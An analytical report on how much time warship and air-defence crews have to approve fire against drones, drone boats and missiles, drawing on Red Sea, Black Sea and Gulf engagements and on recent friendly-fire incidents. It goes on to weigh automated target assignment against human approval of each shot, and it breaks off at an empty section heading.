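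By the end of 2024, warships could adjust their radar settings and tactics within hours using analysis from ashore. Cooper said that USS Stockdale had done so at least three times in the six to nine hours before it came under attack (Defense One's *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red Sea combat* (2025)). The Navy hasn't disclosed the settings. Detecting a sea-skimming missile five kilometres farther away would give the crew another 19 seconds, roughly enough time for one more decision.

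The lessons also reached the Navy's schools. Robertson now directs the surface fleet's advanced tactical training, though he said he would change little about how the Carney had prepared. The U.S. Navy (2026) has since moved all its courses for tactics instructors to a new school in San Diego, but it doesn't explicitly attribute the move to its experience in the Red Sea.

Crews also changed which weapons they used. Bryan Clark, a former submariner at the Hudson Institute, told Navy Times that ships had thrown the "kitchen sink" at the first drones and had since made more use of jamming, guns and cheaper interceptors. Robertson's crew found that some targets flew predictably enough for the five-inch gun. Saving missiles this way leaves less time to try again, because the crew must let the drone come closer. If the first attempt against a slow drone fails, the crew has almost seven minutes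 for another at 20 km but 100 seconds at 5 km.

### How far raids of twenty weapons test a crew

By February 2024 the US Navy had shot down more than 95 Houthi drones and missiles, CBS reported. Russia launched more than four times that number of drones at Ukraine in the night into 1 November 2026. The Carney stopped a wave of 14 drones on 16 December 2023, according to Navy CRF's *USS Carney takes out drone swarm in the Red Sea* (2023), but a wave of that size would be small by Kyiv's standards. The Laboon and the Eisenhower's jets needed ten hours to deal with 17 weapons on 26 December, which again suggests that most came singly or in small groups.

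These engagements are good evidence that trained crews can make firing decisions within seconds when a few fast weapons arrive. They don't show how the same crews would cope with a hundred drones, because no crew in the published accounts faced that many. Clark warned in June 2024 that the Houthis were close to mounting attacks that the Navy couldn't stop every time. Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, who heads the US Army's space and missile defence command, thinks American forces can handle attacks of the current size but that swarms will soon be large enough to overwhelm them.

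A large raid could also use up a ship's missiles. Nieberg quotes Fabian Hinz of the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a think tank, who says Western warships are limited by the number of interceptors they can carry and by the difficulty of restocking. A destroyer like the Carney carries up to 90 anti-aircraft missiles, enough for 45 targets if it fires two at each. One officer taking 20 seconds over each drone would approve those 45 interceptions in 15 minutes, so a mass of slow drones would soon leave the ship short of missiles even if a person approved every shot. Ballistic missiles would instead leave the captain short of time. Three arriving within the same 15 seconds would need only six interceptors, but the captain would have no more than five seconds to decide on each unless he ordered fire at all three at once.

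## Do attacks by uncrewed boats put the same pressure on warship crews?

An uncrewed boat loaded with explosives travels at less than half the speed of a piston-engined Shahed, so a crew that sees it early has minutes to decide. Yet over five weeks in early 2024, Ukrainian boats sank three Russian warships whose crews were shooting at them.

### How the boats reach a ship

The Magura V5, a plastic boat about 5.5 metres long, sank all three ships. It cruises at 22 knots and sprints at 42 (78 km/h), according to *Ukrainian Drone Boats Sink Russian Navy Patrol Ship* (Newdick, 2024). It usually carries 250 kg of explosive, at least five times as much as a Shahed. Group 13, a unit of Ukraine's military intelligence, operates the boats. Much of what the public knows about the attacks comes from the unit's commander, who uses the call sign Thirteen, or from his agency.

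The boats cross the open sea on autopilot, then distant pilots steer them for the attack by video over a satellite link. Thirteen told the BBC's *Ukraine war* that the boats give off little heat and that radars struggle to detect the plastic. By the horizon formula used for ground radars, an antenna 15 metres above the water has a clear line to a boat half a metre high from almost 19 km away. But ships' radars typically detect the boats only a few kilometres out, Thirteen said in Ukrainska Pravda's *The war at sea rages on* (2025). The boats escape detection at longer range because their small plastic hulls return weak echoes among those from the waves, not because the curve of the Earth hides them.

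Group 13 attacks at night with several boats. In *The first drone is a "bully"* (Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, 2024), Thirteen calls the first boat a "bully" that only has to start a fight, wherever it hits. Later boats often steer for the hole an earlier one made. Human pilots coordinate the boats, so this isn't a swarm in the engineers' sense, but the boats work together far more closely than the Shaheds in a mass raid.

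### Three sinkings

Ukrainian uncrewed boats sank the Ivanovets, a small Russian missile ship, on the night of 31 January in Lake Donuzlav, an inlet in Crimea. One of the pilots told Ataman, Pleitgen and Tarasova-Markina that ten boats attacked and six hit (*A Ukrainian pilot outlines how drones powered by jet skis*). The security consultancy Ambrey counted at most six boats, according to The Maritime Executive's *Ukraine Sinks Another Russian Warship Using Drone Boats* (2024). Altair's *Iwanowiec zatopiony?* (2024) reported that the first hit damaged the ship's propulsion and left it unable to move. Ukrainian footage shows rounds from the ship striking the water as the boats close in. The pilot said the ship's cannon were better suited to fighting other ships.

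Two weeks later the landing ship Tsezar Kunikov sailed towards a group of boats that had been sent after a different target. TWZ's *Russian Ship Under Drone Boat Attack Seen In Dramatic Onboard Video* relays an unverified Russian account that circulated with a video apparently filmed by a crew member. According to this account, the fight lasted 20 minutes and the crew destroyed the first four of ten boats. The fifth hit the stern and immobilised the ship, and the next four hit its port side. Ukraine's intelligence chief also reported five hits. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Russian Ship's Desperate Attempt to Fight Off Drone Boats* (2024) notes that the crew in the video fired small arms, not deck guns or close-in weapons.

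The patrol ship Sergei Kotov survived two attacks in 2023. Before the third, Group 13 hunted it for almost two days while Russian aircraft failed to find the boats, according to NV's *How Ukrainian naval drones force Russian fleet to abandon Crimea* (2024). In an intercepted call that Ukraine published, a Russian brigade commander said that five boats attacked at 00:50 on 5 March 2024 (Ukrainska Pravda's *5 surface drones destroy Russian patrol ship Sergei Kotov* (2024)). Thirteen told NV that there were eight boats, of which three were damaged and five hit the ship. The Russian commander also described a 40-minute fight, according to Ukrainian News Agency's *We fought with 5 unmanned boats for 40 minutes*, but the BBC wrote that the crew saw the boats too late. Both accounts could be true if the first boats appeared at short range and then chased the ship, which turned sharply and fled among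 civilian vessels.

By the larger counts, Group 13 sent 28 boats at the three ships and 16 of them hit. A crew has to stop every boat, and if the outcomes are independent, as assumed earlier for Ukraine's fire groups, it needs a 93% chance of stopping each of ten boats to have an even chance of stopping them all. The Russian crews stopped well under half. That share is too pessimistic for warships in general, because it comes only from attacks that succeeded. But Ukraine's navy, which knows these weapons well, also lost a ship to one in August 2025, when a Russian boat sank its reconnaissance vessel Simferopol in the Danube estuary, according to The Insider's *First successful Russian naval drone attack sinks Ukrainian Navy reconnaissance ship*.

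### The time available

At 40 knots (74 km/h), a boat first seen 8 km away arrives in about six and a half minutes. The table uses the same window calculation as for drones, on the assumption that the guns must open fire by the time the boat is 1 km away.

| First seen at | Time to decide | Approvals at 20 s each | Time per boat if ten arrive together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 km | 340 s | 17 | 34 s |
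| 4 km | 146 s | 7 | 15 s |
| 2 km | 49 s | 2 | 5 s |

A crew has ample time to deal with one boat, even if they first see it 4 km away. Ten boats first seen at that distance would overwhelm an officer who approved fire on each one separately, and Thirteen's "few kilometres" suggests that distance is realistic. However, a captain who knows that boats are hunting his ship can decide once, ordering his crew to fire at all of them.

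The gunners would still run out of time. A heavy machine gun with a range of 1.5 km can fire at an approaching boat for 73 seconds. If stopping each boat takes 30 seconds, which is a guess, the gun stops two before the rest arrive. Darkness makes this harder, because gunners use tracer rounds to see where they are shooting, and Thirteen told the BBC that the tracers also show his pilots which way to dodge.

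### Late sighting or slow approval?

The ships were most likely lost because their crews saw the boats late and could not hit enough of them. Footage from all three attacks shows the crews firing, so by then they had permission to fire or didn't need it. Neither the Tsezar Kunikov nor the Sergei Kotov faced more than ten boats. If the Russian accounts of 20 and 40 minutes are right, an officer approving interceptions one by one, at 20 seconds each, could have approved 60 on the Tsezar Kunikov and 120 on the Sergei Kotov.

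Slow approval may still have done some harm at the start. Half a minute's hesitation over a boat 2 km away would use up most of the time in the table's last row. It is also unclear why the Tsezar Kunikov's crew relied on small arms. The larger guns may have been unmanned or unable to aim at boats so close, or their crews may have been waiting for an order. Russia doesn't appear to have published an inquiry into any of the losses, and no public record shows when each crew first detected the boats or opened fire. The evidence is weakest for the Ivanovets, because nobody has said how long that fight lasted.

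### The Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz

The Houthis also used explosive boats in 2024, mainly against merchant ships. In June one hit the bulk carrier Tutor, which later sank. An unarmed crew has no means of intercepting a boat, so it doesn't have to decide whether to intercept one. The ship's protection depends on whether a nearby warship or aircraft notices the boat.

Tankers in and near the Gulf have had the same problem since the war with Iran began. On 1 March 2026 an uncrewed boat struck the MKD VYOM 44 nautical miles off Oman and killed one crew member, Britain's maritime agency reported. Days later a small craft rammed the anchored Sonangol Namibe near an Iraqi port and exploded. An Ambrey specialist blamed Iran for the second attack, but Reuters could not establish who was behind either, according to The Straits Times' *Sea drones target oil tankers in the Middle East*.

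No public report shows that an explosive boat has hit an American warship in this war. On 7 May Iran attacked three destroyers in the Strait of Hormuz with missiles, drones and small boats, and CENTCOM said none was hit, according to Schuler's *U.S. Confirms Iranian Attack on U.S. Navy Destroyers in Strait of Hormuz* (2026). CENTCOM didn't say whether the boats had crews. On 29 November American forces struck an uncrewed Iranian boat that they suspected of laying mines, according to Newsweek's *Iran’s Emerging Drone Navy Could Cost the US Dearly* (2026).

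The United States has reportedly also used explosive boats. Fleming (2026) wrote in *The Red Sea Escalation* that three of them struck a submarine maintenance facility inside Iran's Bandar Abbas naval base in July. If so, the boats got into a guarded harbour.

Naval analysts worry about larger attacks. Osborn argues in *Deck-Mounted Guns, Missiles & Air Power* that many boats filled with explosives could approach from more directions than a ship's deck guns can cover. Because the strait is narrow, the boats could also start close to their targets. Escorts would have to protect merchant ships as well as themselves, which Sidharth Kaushal of RUSI expects to take a large number of vessels (Kent, 2026, *Iran’s ‘mosquito fleet’ means its battered navy still has bite*). An attack like that of 7 May also forces a captain to watch for boats while a ballistic missile may leave him seconds to decide.

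### Telling an attacker from a fishing boat

Ukraine could close its airspace to civilian flights, but clearing civilian vessels from a busy strait is harder. Merchant ships broadcast their identity by radio, whereas international rules don't require small fishing boats to do so. A radar echo without a broadcast may therefore be an attacker or a fishing boat.

Speed helps crews tell attack boats from civilian ones, since few fishing boats head straight for a warship at 40 knots. But an attacker can approach slowly and sprint only at the end. A boat that starts a 40-knot sprint 2 km away reaches the ship in just over a minute and a half, and the crew has less time than that to open fire.

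Iran also uses civilian types of vessel. Kent, citing the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, writes that the naval arm of Iran's Revolutionary Guards has converted fishing dhows (traditional wooden boats) for covert work such as minelaying. *U.S. Forces Destroy Iranian-Linked Dhow Accused of Targeting Navy Ships* (Schuler, 2026) reports that on 6 October American forces destroyed a dhow that they said was conducting surveillance and helping Iran to target their warships. A crew may need hours of observation to judge what a dhow is doing, and it doesn't have that time once a boat is racing towards its ship.

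The two sides can also disagree about what the target was. In September CENTCOM said it had destroyed two small Iranian boats that were trying to seize an American surveillance boat. A day earlier Iranian state media had reported an attack on two fishing boats that left several fishermen missing, according to Associated Press' *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats* (2026). The reports may describe the same boats. A misidentified boat probably has people in it who could be killed, whereas a target the size of a Shahed drone rarely carries anyone.

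### Defences and what they leave to a person

Helicopters extend the engagement window the most. A boat that a helicopter spots 40 km from the ship needs 32 minutes to arrive at 40 knots, which is enough time for the helicopter's crew to inspect it through a camera and for a person to approve each shot. In May, American helicopters sank six small Iranian boats on the first day of a mission to escort merchant ships, according to Task & Purpose's *US Army and Navy helicopters sink six Iranian small boats, commander says*. Osborn lists guns, Hellfire missiles and laser-guided rockets as weapons for helicopters.

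But the helicopters are vulnerable. Russia began hunting the Maguras from the air in 2024, which Thirteen said disrupted his unit's missions. In response, Ukraine armed some boats with anti-aircraft missiles, which shot down two Russian helicopters on 31 December 2024. According to Thirteen, Russia then stopped sending helicopters against the boats, and its planes attacked from a distance and mostly missed. In June 2026 an Iranian Shahed struck an American Apache that was guarding tankers in the strait, according to i24NEWS's *Trump reveals secret US mission Apache helicopter was executing* (2026). An uncrewed American boat rescued its two pilots (The Maritime Executive's *USV Rescues Two U.S. Army Helicopter Pilots*).

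When a boat gets past the aircraft, a ship relies on its guns. Thirteen said in Militarnyi's *Russia has no significant capabilities to use naval drones* that large-calibre machine guns are the main defence against the Maguras. The gunner has to recognise the boat, aim and fire within about a minute. A gun that fires automatically, like the Phalanx, would react faster. Its automatic mode is much safer to use against missiles than against boats, though, because an explosive boat can look like a fishing boat, while no civilian craft flies like a missile.

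Russia protects its harbours with floating booms, nets and old barges, which need no decision from a crew during an attack. But Ukraine's boats jump over the weak points at speed, or the first boat blows a gap for the others.

Navies can also send out uncrewed boats of their own. The US Navy uses Saildrones to watch shipping in the Gulf region, and people make any decision to fire. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, says its Sea Baby boats fired on Russian helicopters, aircraft and patrol boats with machine guns that target automatically. An operator could still decide when such a gun fires. Thirteen expects fights between armed uncrewed boats next.

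*Hormuz and the Era of Assymetry*, a Maritime Executive article by retired naval authors, argues for a gradual move towards autonomy because cheap swarms can saturate a ship's defences. The Black Sea losses support automatic tracking more than automatic permission to fire. Software that detected a boat among the waves earlier and kept a gun pointed at it would address the two most likely causes of the sinkings, and an officer could still give the order to fire. The officer would also have to consider what lies behind the target. Thirteen says that during one attack on Novorossiysk, the Russians hit a number of their own buildings while firing at his boats.

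## Why do defenders shoot down friendly and civilian aircraft during mass attacks?

Defenders mostly fire at friendly and civilian aircraft when they expect an attack and don't receive the signals that would identify the aircraft. In the Second World War, Allied gunners on shore and on ships mistook 144 American transport planes carrying 2,000 paratroopers for enemy raiders and destroyed 23 of them (U.S. Naval Institute, *Friend or Foe*, 1989).

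Five recent cases are public, though the evidence for them varies a great deal.

| Date and place | Who fired | Outcome | State of the inquiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024, Red Sea | German frigate Hessen | Missed an American MQ-9 drone | Germany admitted the error |
| 26 August 2024, Ukraine | Disputed | F-16 lost, pilot killed | No public finding |
| 22 December 2024, Red Sea | American cruiser Gettysburg | One F/A-18 lost, another narrowly missed | Navy report published in December 2025 |
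| 25 December 2024, near Grozny | Russian air defences | Airliner crashed, 38 dead | Still open in May 2026 |
| 2 March 2026, Kuwait | Reportedly a Kuwaiti fighter pilot | Three F-15Es lost, all six crew survived | No findings published |

### How a defender recognises a friendly aircraft

Military aircraft carry an Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) transponder, which replies to coded radio signals from ships and missile batteries. In the current version, Mode 5, only friendly units can send the correct reply. American jets also broadcast their position and identity over a data network called Link 16. Air defence crews can also check the flight plan, call the pilot, or recognise a jet by its radar emissions.

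A transponder reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply proves little, because the transponder may be broken or the reply may get lost on the way to the operator's screen. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three American cruisers, writes in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that a strike group under attack is meant to shoot down anything "not positively identified as friendly". Under that rule, a missing reply is enough to make an aircraft a target.

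How often the rule goes wrong depends on the equipment. If f is the share of tracks that are friendly and s is the chance that a friendly aircraft's answer doesn't arrive, the friendly share of the silent tracks is

f × s / (f × s + 1 − f)

If ten of every 100 tracks are friendly and 5% of friendly aircraft fail to answer an IFF query, only about one silent track in 180 is friendly. If the IFF equipment stops working altogether, no friendly aircraft answers and one silent track in ten is friendly. The screen may look the same in both cases, so an officer who doesn't know about the fault will be far too confident that a silent track is hostile.

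### The Gettysburg's two missiles

This happened on the cruiser USS Gettysburg, in the only one of the five cases with a detailed published investigation. On 21 December 2024, jets from the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman attacked Houthi targets in Yemen. The Houthis responded with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Navy expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike jets to defend the ships.

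The Gettysburg was in charge of the group's air defence but had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had taken no part in planning that day's strike, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Its IFF equipment had been failing on and off, sometimes showing old replies and sometimes no Mode 5 replies. Link 16 was also unreliable and went down for about three hours that evening.

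The watch in the Gettysburg's combat information centre changed while the jets were flying back. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the new operators didn't know the IFF system was faulty. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage to let its helicopter land, and a radar plane overhead was having trouble with its radar. Sailors on the ship believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, so they tagged two returning jets as "unknown" and then took them for cruise missiles.

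At about 2.25 a.m. local time the Gettysburg fired at the first jet, which was about to land on the carrier. The pilot and weapons officer at first thought the missile was heading for a drone, then saw it turn towards them and ejected. Within about a minute the ship fired at the second jet. Its pilot accelerated, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it. The ship targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire.

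People elsewhere in the group noticed the mistake almost at once. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), a military lawyer on the group's staff saw friendly markings on the supposed missile just as the firing began, and a voice on the radio then said "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain could have stopped the firing on the admiral's behalf but gave no order to do so for almost five minutes.

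The investigators called the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent". They found that he had lost track of the situation and that his team could not help him regain it. They also criticised the crew for relying too heavily on information from the ship's systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025). In its summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the Navy blames too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group, and a crew that didn't challenge the captain's decisions enough. The summary omits the faulty equipment that the full report describes at length.

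Eyer, writing ten months before the Navy published its report, put more of the blame on software. He says the Aegis combat system automatically sends a Mode 5 query before every missile launch and blocks the shot if the target replies. By his account, a fault that night held up three kinds of message inside the ship's computers, including the Mode 5 replies. One operator had received a friendly reply from the jet before the helicopter landed, but the jet then disappeared from the reduced radar coverage and came back as a new track. Another operator recognised the jet from its radar emissions and pressed a button to report it, but that report was held up too.

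Eyer relied on unnamed sources, so his details are less certain than the Navy's, but the official findings support his main point. A senior officer told reporters that the fault between Aegis and IFF affected ships "across the board", and the Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis software.

Fatigue is harder to assess. The investigation noted that it may have played a role, according to a Business Insider article reposted by Ubiratã Online, which adds that the cruiser Gettysburg had been fending off Houthi missiles and drones shortly before. But the operators who misread the screens had only just come on watch, so they were probably less tired than the people they replaced. They also knew less about the state of the equipment, and the watch change, which is the usual remedy for fatigue, seems to have contributed to the error.

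### Kuwait after a drone got through

On 1 March 2026 an Iranian drone hit Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six American soldiers. Radar had not detected it and no alarm sounded, according to an Army report obtained by the Associated Press (Inquisitr, *Army assigns no blame in Kuwait drone strike that killed 6*, 2026).

Early the next morning, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es within a short time. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Many people took this to mean ground-launched missiles, but two days later the *Wall Street Journal* reported that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 might be responsible, citing three people familiar with the initial reports (The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire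 Incident* (2026)). The *Journal*'s sources said one pilot had fired three missiles, and Kuwaiti forces were already on edge after the drone strike when their radar showed the jets approaching (The Daily Beast's *Trump Humiliated by Allied Pilot* (2026)).

Officially unconfirmed videos of the incident seem to show the F/A-18 close enough to see its target. A former F/A-18 pilot quoted in The War Zone's *Kuwaiti F/A-18’s Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (2026) had "no idea how someone could make this mistake" three times. His best explanation was that a ground controller had wrongly told the attacking pilot that the jets were hostile, and that the pilot then saw what he expected to see. The former pilot thought even that was barely plausible.

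There is a precedent from 1994, though, when two American F-15 pilots looked at two American Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq and still shot them down, killing 26 people. The danger in Kuwait was also real, because a Qatari fighter shot down two Iranian bombers that same week. As late as September 2026, Congressional Research Service data still listed the three F-15Es as friendly-fire losses, according to *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026). Neither CENTCOM nor Kuwait appears to have published a finding on the cause.

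If the *Journal*'s sources are right, the drone strike may have made the defenders quicker to fire. That can be a reasonable response up to a point. Suppose a crew thinks a track is hostile with probability h. If letting a hostile one through costs D lives and shooting down a friendly one costs F, then firing saves lives on average when

h > F / (F + D)

If a drone would kill six people, as one did at Port Shuaiba, firing at what might be a friendly jet with two people on board reduces expected deaths only if the chance that the target is a hostile drone is above 25%. For an airliner carrying 67 people, the threshold is 92%. Most drones that get through kill nobody, so realistic thresholds are higher. A crew that has just lost colleagues is likely to overestimate both the number of people a drone would kill and the chance that the target is hostile.

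### When the crew lacks information from others

The frigate Hessen fired two missiles at an American drone while protecting ships from the Houthis. Neither missile reached the drone because the frigate's radar malfunctioned, according to Business Insider. Germany's defence ministry said afterwards that the crew had asked allies in the area about the drone before firing, but nobody had identified it as theirs. The crew had not reached the unit that could have identified it.

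Poor coordination may also explain Ukraine's first loss of an F-16, during a large Russian missile and drone attack. The General Staff said that it lost contact with the jet as it approached another target. Mariana Bezuhla, a member of parliament, said that a Ukrainian Patriot had shot it down because units hadn't coordinated. The air force commander rejected her claim, and the *Wall Street Journal* cited an American official who said early reports pointed to pilot error. President Zelensky dismissed the commander four days after the crash but didn't publicly connect the two events. While the cause is disputed, the case is weak evidence about why friendly fire happens.

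The evidence is much stronger for Azerbaijan Airlines flight 8243. The Embraer 190 was flying from Baku to Grozny with 67 people on board when it came under fire during a drone alert. It crossed the Caspian Sea and crashed near Aktau in Kazakhstan. Report.az's *Interim report says AZAL plane was shot down over Grozny* cites preliminary data that point to a Russian Pantsir-S and to electronic jamming that reportedly disabled the plane's communications. If so, Russia's own jamming may have made the airliner harder to contact when Russian air defence crews most needed to identify it.

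Vladimir Putin acknowledged in October 2025 that two Russian missiles had exploded near the Azerbaijan Airlines plane. He said the defenders had been responding to Ukrainian drones and mentioned technical faults in the air defence system. Kazakhstan's interim report in December said that warhead fragments had "presumably" damaged the aircraft, but investigators couldn't establish where the warhead came from, according to OC Media's *Kazakhstan’s interim report finds ‘warhead elements’ caused Azerbaijan Airlines crash*.

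It is also unclear who ordered the shots. The Azerbaijani outlet Minval published an anonymous letter and audio recordings that it said proved the Russian military had ordered the strike. The letter described faults in the communications equipment (MCAC's *New evidence suggests Russian forces shot down Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243* (2025)). Nobody has independently verified this material. If it is genuine, a person approved the launch while unable to communicate properly with those who might have stopped it.

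Kazakhstan's deputy prime minister said the investigators of the AZAL plane crash near Aktau had received all the expert assessments and were agreeing on their conclusions (The Astana Times, *AZAL Plane Crash Investigation Near Aktau Enters Final Stage*). The commission was still working on 1 May 2026 (Caucasian Knot, *Kazakhstan's Ministry of Transport has not closed its investigation*, 2026).

Grozny's defenders had an airliner on approach and drones in the air at the same time. Closing the airspace would have prevented this accident, but only if the closure had taken effect before the plane reached the defended area.

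### How small error rates add up

Even a crew that rarely makes mistakes will eventually make one if it sees enough friendly aircraft. If the chance of misidentifying each friendly track is p, the chance of at least one error among n tracks is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a crew misidentifies 1% of friendly tracks and handles ten a night, the chance of at least one error is about 10% a night. Over thirty nights it is about 95%, with an average of three errors. To keep the thirty-night risk below 5%, the crew would have to misidentify no more than about one friendly track in 5,800.

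| Chance of error per friendly track | Ten tracks, one night | Ten tracks a night for thirty nights |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 26% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 3% |

The 1% misidentification rate is illustrative, and it is far too high for US Navy crews on a normal night. At that rate, a carrier that lands 30 jets a day would have one misidentified about every three days. Not every misidentification leads to a shot, because someone may notice the error in time.

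The formula also assumes that errors are independent, but in practice they come in groups. The Gettysburg's crew misjudged several jets within minutes because of the same faulty displays, and the Kuwaiti pilot reportedly shot down three aircraft. If every error affected three aircraft and the average stayed at three aircraft in thirty nights, the chance of at least one incident would drop from 95% to about 63%. Defenders would have more nights without an incident, but each incident would be worse, and a long quiet spell would be weaker evidence that their system was safe.

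Adding a second check may achieve little if it relies on the same information as the first. Suppose the IFF equipment fails to identify one friendly aircraft in 100, and an operator with independent information, such as a radio call to the pilot, misses one in ten of those errors. Both checks then fail for one aircraft in 1,000. If the operator only looks at the IFF display, the rate stays at one in 100.

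Ukraine's interceptor drones can quickly increase the number of friendly tracks. Syrskyi reported 6,300 interceptor sorties in February 2026, an average of 225 a night. If crews mistook 1% of them for Russian drones, they would make about two such errors a night. Shooting at a $2,300 interceptor matters far less than shooting at an F-16 or an airliner, but interceptors may be flying at the same time as such aircraft.

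### Would automatic fire cause fewer wrong shots?

One possible conclusion from these cases is that people made the errors, so machines could prevent some of them. Investigators found "multiple data points" that should have shown the Gettysburg's crew that the jets were friendly, according to The Washington Times. Software can keep a record of a fault through a change of watch, predict where a lost track should reappear and compare any new track with that position. The US Navy's inquiry into the cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people, found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the plane climbing while sailors reported that it was descending towards them.

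The other conclusion is that human approval catches too few mistakes and that faster firing would cause more. The Gettysburg's captain approved the shots, and the officer who could have overruled him took almost five minutes to act. In that time, a person who needs 20 seconds per approval can order 15 launches, while a machine firing every five seconds could launch 60 missiles if it had enough missiles and targets. An automatic system using the same faulty data and the same rule about silent aircraft would have made the same mistake, and it might have fired at the third jet too.

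New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* treats the Kuwait case as a warning against AI systems. The case is a poor fit if a pilot fired at jets he could see, and no published account shows that AI chose the targets. The magazine's other examples are more relevant, including the British Tornado and the US Navy jet that Patriot missiles shot down in 2003 after their crews failed to veto the shots. The Tornado's transponder had failed to identify it as friendly, and the Patriot crew lacked a piece of equipment that might have prevented the shot.

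How much approval is worth can be put more exactly. If software wrongly selects a friendly aircraft with probability m, and a person stops a share c of those mistakes, the chance of a wrong shot is

m × (1 − c)

Removing a person who catches nine in ten mistakes makes wrong shots ten times as common, unless the new software makes a tenth as many mistakes. Removing a person who catches one in ten makes wrong shots only about 11% more common. The dispute is therefore largely about c, the share of mistakes a person catches, which probably falls when a crew has only seconds for each track.

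Accident records can't show how often officers stop wrong shots. When an officer stops one, there is no wreck and usually no public report, so almost all known cases are failures. The third jet near the Gettysburg is a rare exception, but the published accounts don't explain why the ship held its fire. Accidents with automatic systems are just as hard to interpret, because no armed force says how often it has used automatic modes with friendly aircraft nearby.

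Automation can also prevent a shot. The block in Aegis that Eyer describes already does this, and it would probably have saved both jets if the Mode 5 replies had got through. Such a block only has to recognise friendly aircraft, and it leaves the decision to fire with the crew. It can't protect an airliner, which carries no Mode 5 transponder, or a military jet whose transponder is broken.

Keeping friendly aircraft away helps whether a person or a machine fires. With one friendly track a night instead of ten, the risk over thirty nights in the example drops from 95% to 26%, even though the crew is no more accurate. Ukraine's closed airspace keeps airliners away, but its own fighters still hunt the same drones as its missile crews.

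## What automated counter-drone defences have been proposed and tested?

Proposals for automated air defence differ in which step they would automate. At a symposium in Alabama in August 2025, Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, the American missile-defence commander who expects swarms to outgrow current defences, said he wants a system that can work out what a threat is, identify it with certainty and then "auto-select the right interceptor or non-kinetic capability", meaning a weapon such as a jammer. Defense One headlined its report "Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later", and its reporter wrote in summary that such systems must be trustworthy enough to destroy drones without involving a human. Gainey's quoted list, however, ends with the choice of weapon. "We will push the boundaries on that, because we have to," he said. He also thought that more sensors, intelligence and people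 would matter more than automation.

Others would go further, for different reasons. Honcharuk, the former Ukrainian prime minister, wants automation to replace teams of pilots, and the Russian analyst Asafyev wants it to partly make up for reservists' lack of training. Neither argument depends on how long approval takes. Grigoraș and Mușat, by contrast, base their argument on crews' workload.

A defence can automate the choice of weapon without automating the permission to fire, and most published research is about the choice.

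### Choosing which targets to shoot at

Engineers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. The defender gives each target a value V, which is the damage it would do if it got through, and estimates the chance p that a given interceptor will hit it. The best plan is the one that minimises

expected loss = Σᵢ Vᵢ × Πⱼ (1 − pᵢⱼ)

The product over all interceptors j sent at target i is the chance that they all miss. If none are sent, the defender should expect to lose the target's full value.

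Suppose a crew has two interceptors, each with a 70% chance of hitting, and two drones are approaching.

| Values of the two targets | One interceptor at each | Both at the first target |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 4 | 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.2 | 0.09 × 10 + 4 = 4.9 |
| 10 and 2 | 0.3 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.6 | 0.09 × 10 + 2 = 2.9 |

The crew should split its shots in the first case and double up in the second. A second shot at the first target helps only if the first shot missed, so it saves V₁ × (1 − p) × p on average, while a shot at the other target saves V₂ × p. Doubling up is better when V₂ is less than (1 − p) × V₁, which is 3 here. If interceptors hit 90% of the time, this threshold drops to 1, so a crew with better interceptors should usually spread its shots more widely.

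Software can extend this comparison by assigning each interceptor in turn to the target where it saves the most. If the targets are worth 10, 4 and 2, the first interceptor goes to the target worth 10 and saves 7, and the second goes to the target worth 4 and saves 2.8. The third goes to the target worth 10 again, because it saves 2.1 there and would save only 1.4 against the target worth 2. This method finds the best plan if every interceptor has the same chance of stopping a given target.

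In practice, the chance of a hit depends on the weapon and the target. A machine gun can't reach a high drone, and a slow interceptor can't catch a jet. No known method is guaranteed to find the best plan quickly in every large case. Even four guns facing 50 drones can choose their targets in 6.25 million ways. Real systems therefore use approximate methods, whose plans may be slightly worse than the best one but take a fraction of a second to compute.

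The defender can do much better if there is time to see the result of one shot before taking the next. With the targets worth 10 and 4, the crew would fire at the more valuable target first, then use the second interceptor on the same target if it survived or on the other if it didn't. This cuts the expected loss from 4.2 to 2.94, as much as raising the hit rate from 70% to 79% would. A saturation attack removes this advantage when the drones arrive too close together for the crew to check the first result before firing again.

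The calculation also depends on judgments that somebody has to make beforehand:

- A person has to set the values. Software can calculate that a power station is worth two shots, but only after someone has decided how it compares with a block of flats.
- A track that may be a decoy should count for less. If a target worth 10 has a 30% chance of carrying a warhead, it counts as 3, and a certain target worth 4 comes first.
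- The formula puts no value on an unused interceptor, so the software would fire everything it had. If a commander decides that each interceptor will be worth 2.5 in a later raid, the crew in the three-target example should fire two and keep the third.
- The formula contains no friendly aircraft. If the software has mistaken an airliner for a drone, it will calculate the best way to shoot it down.

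### What simulations of automated defence found

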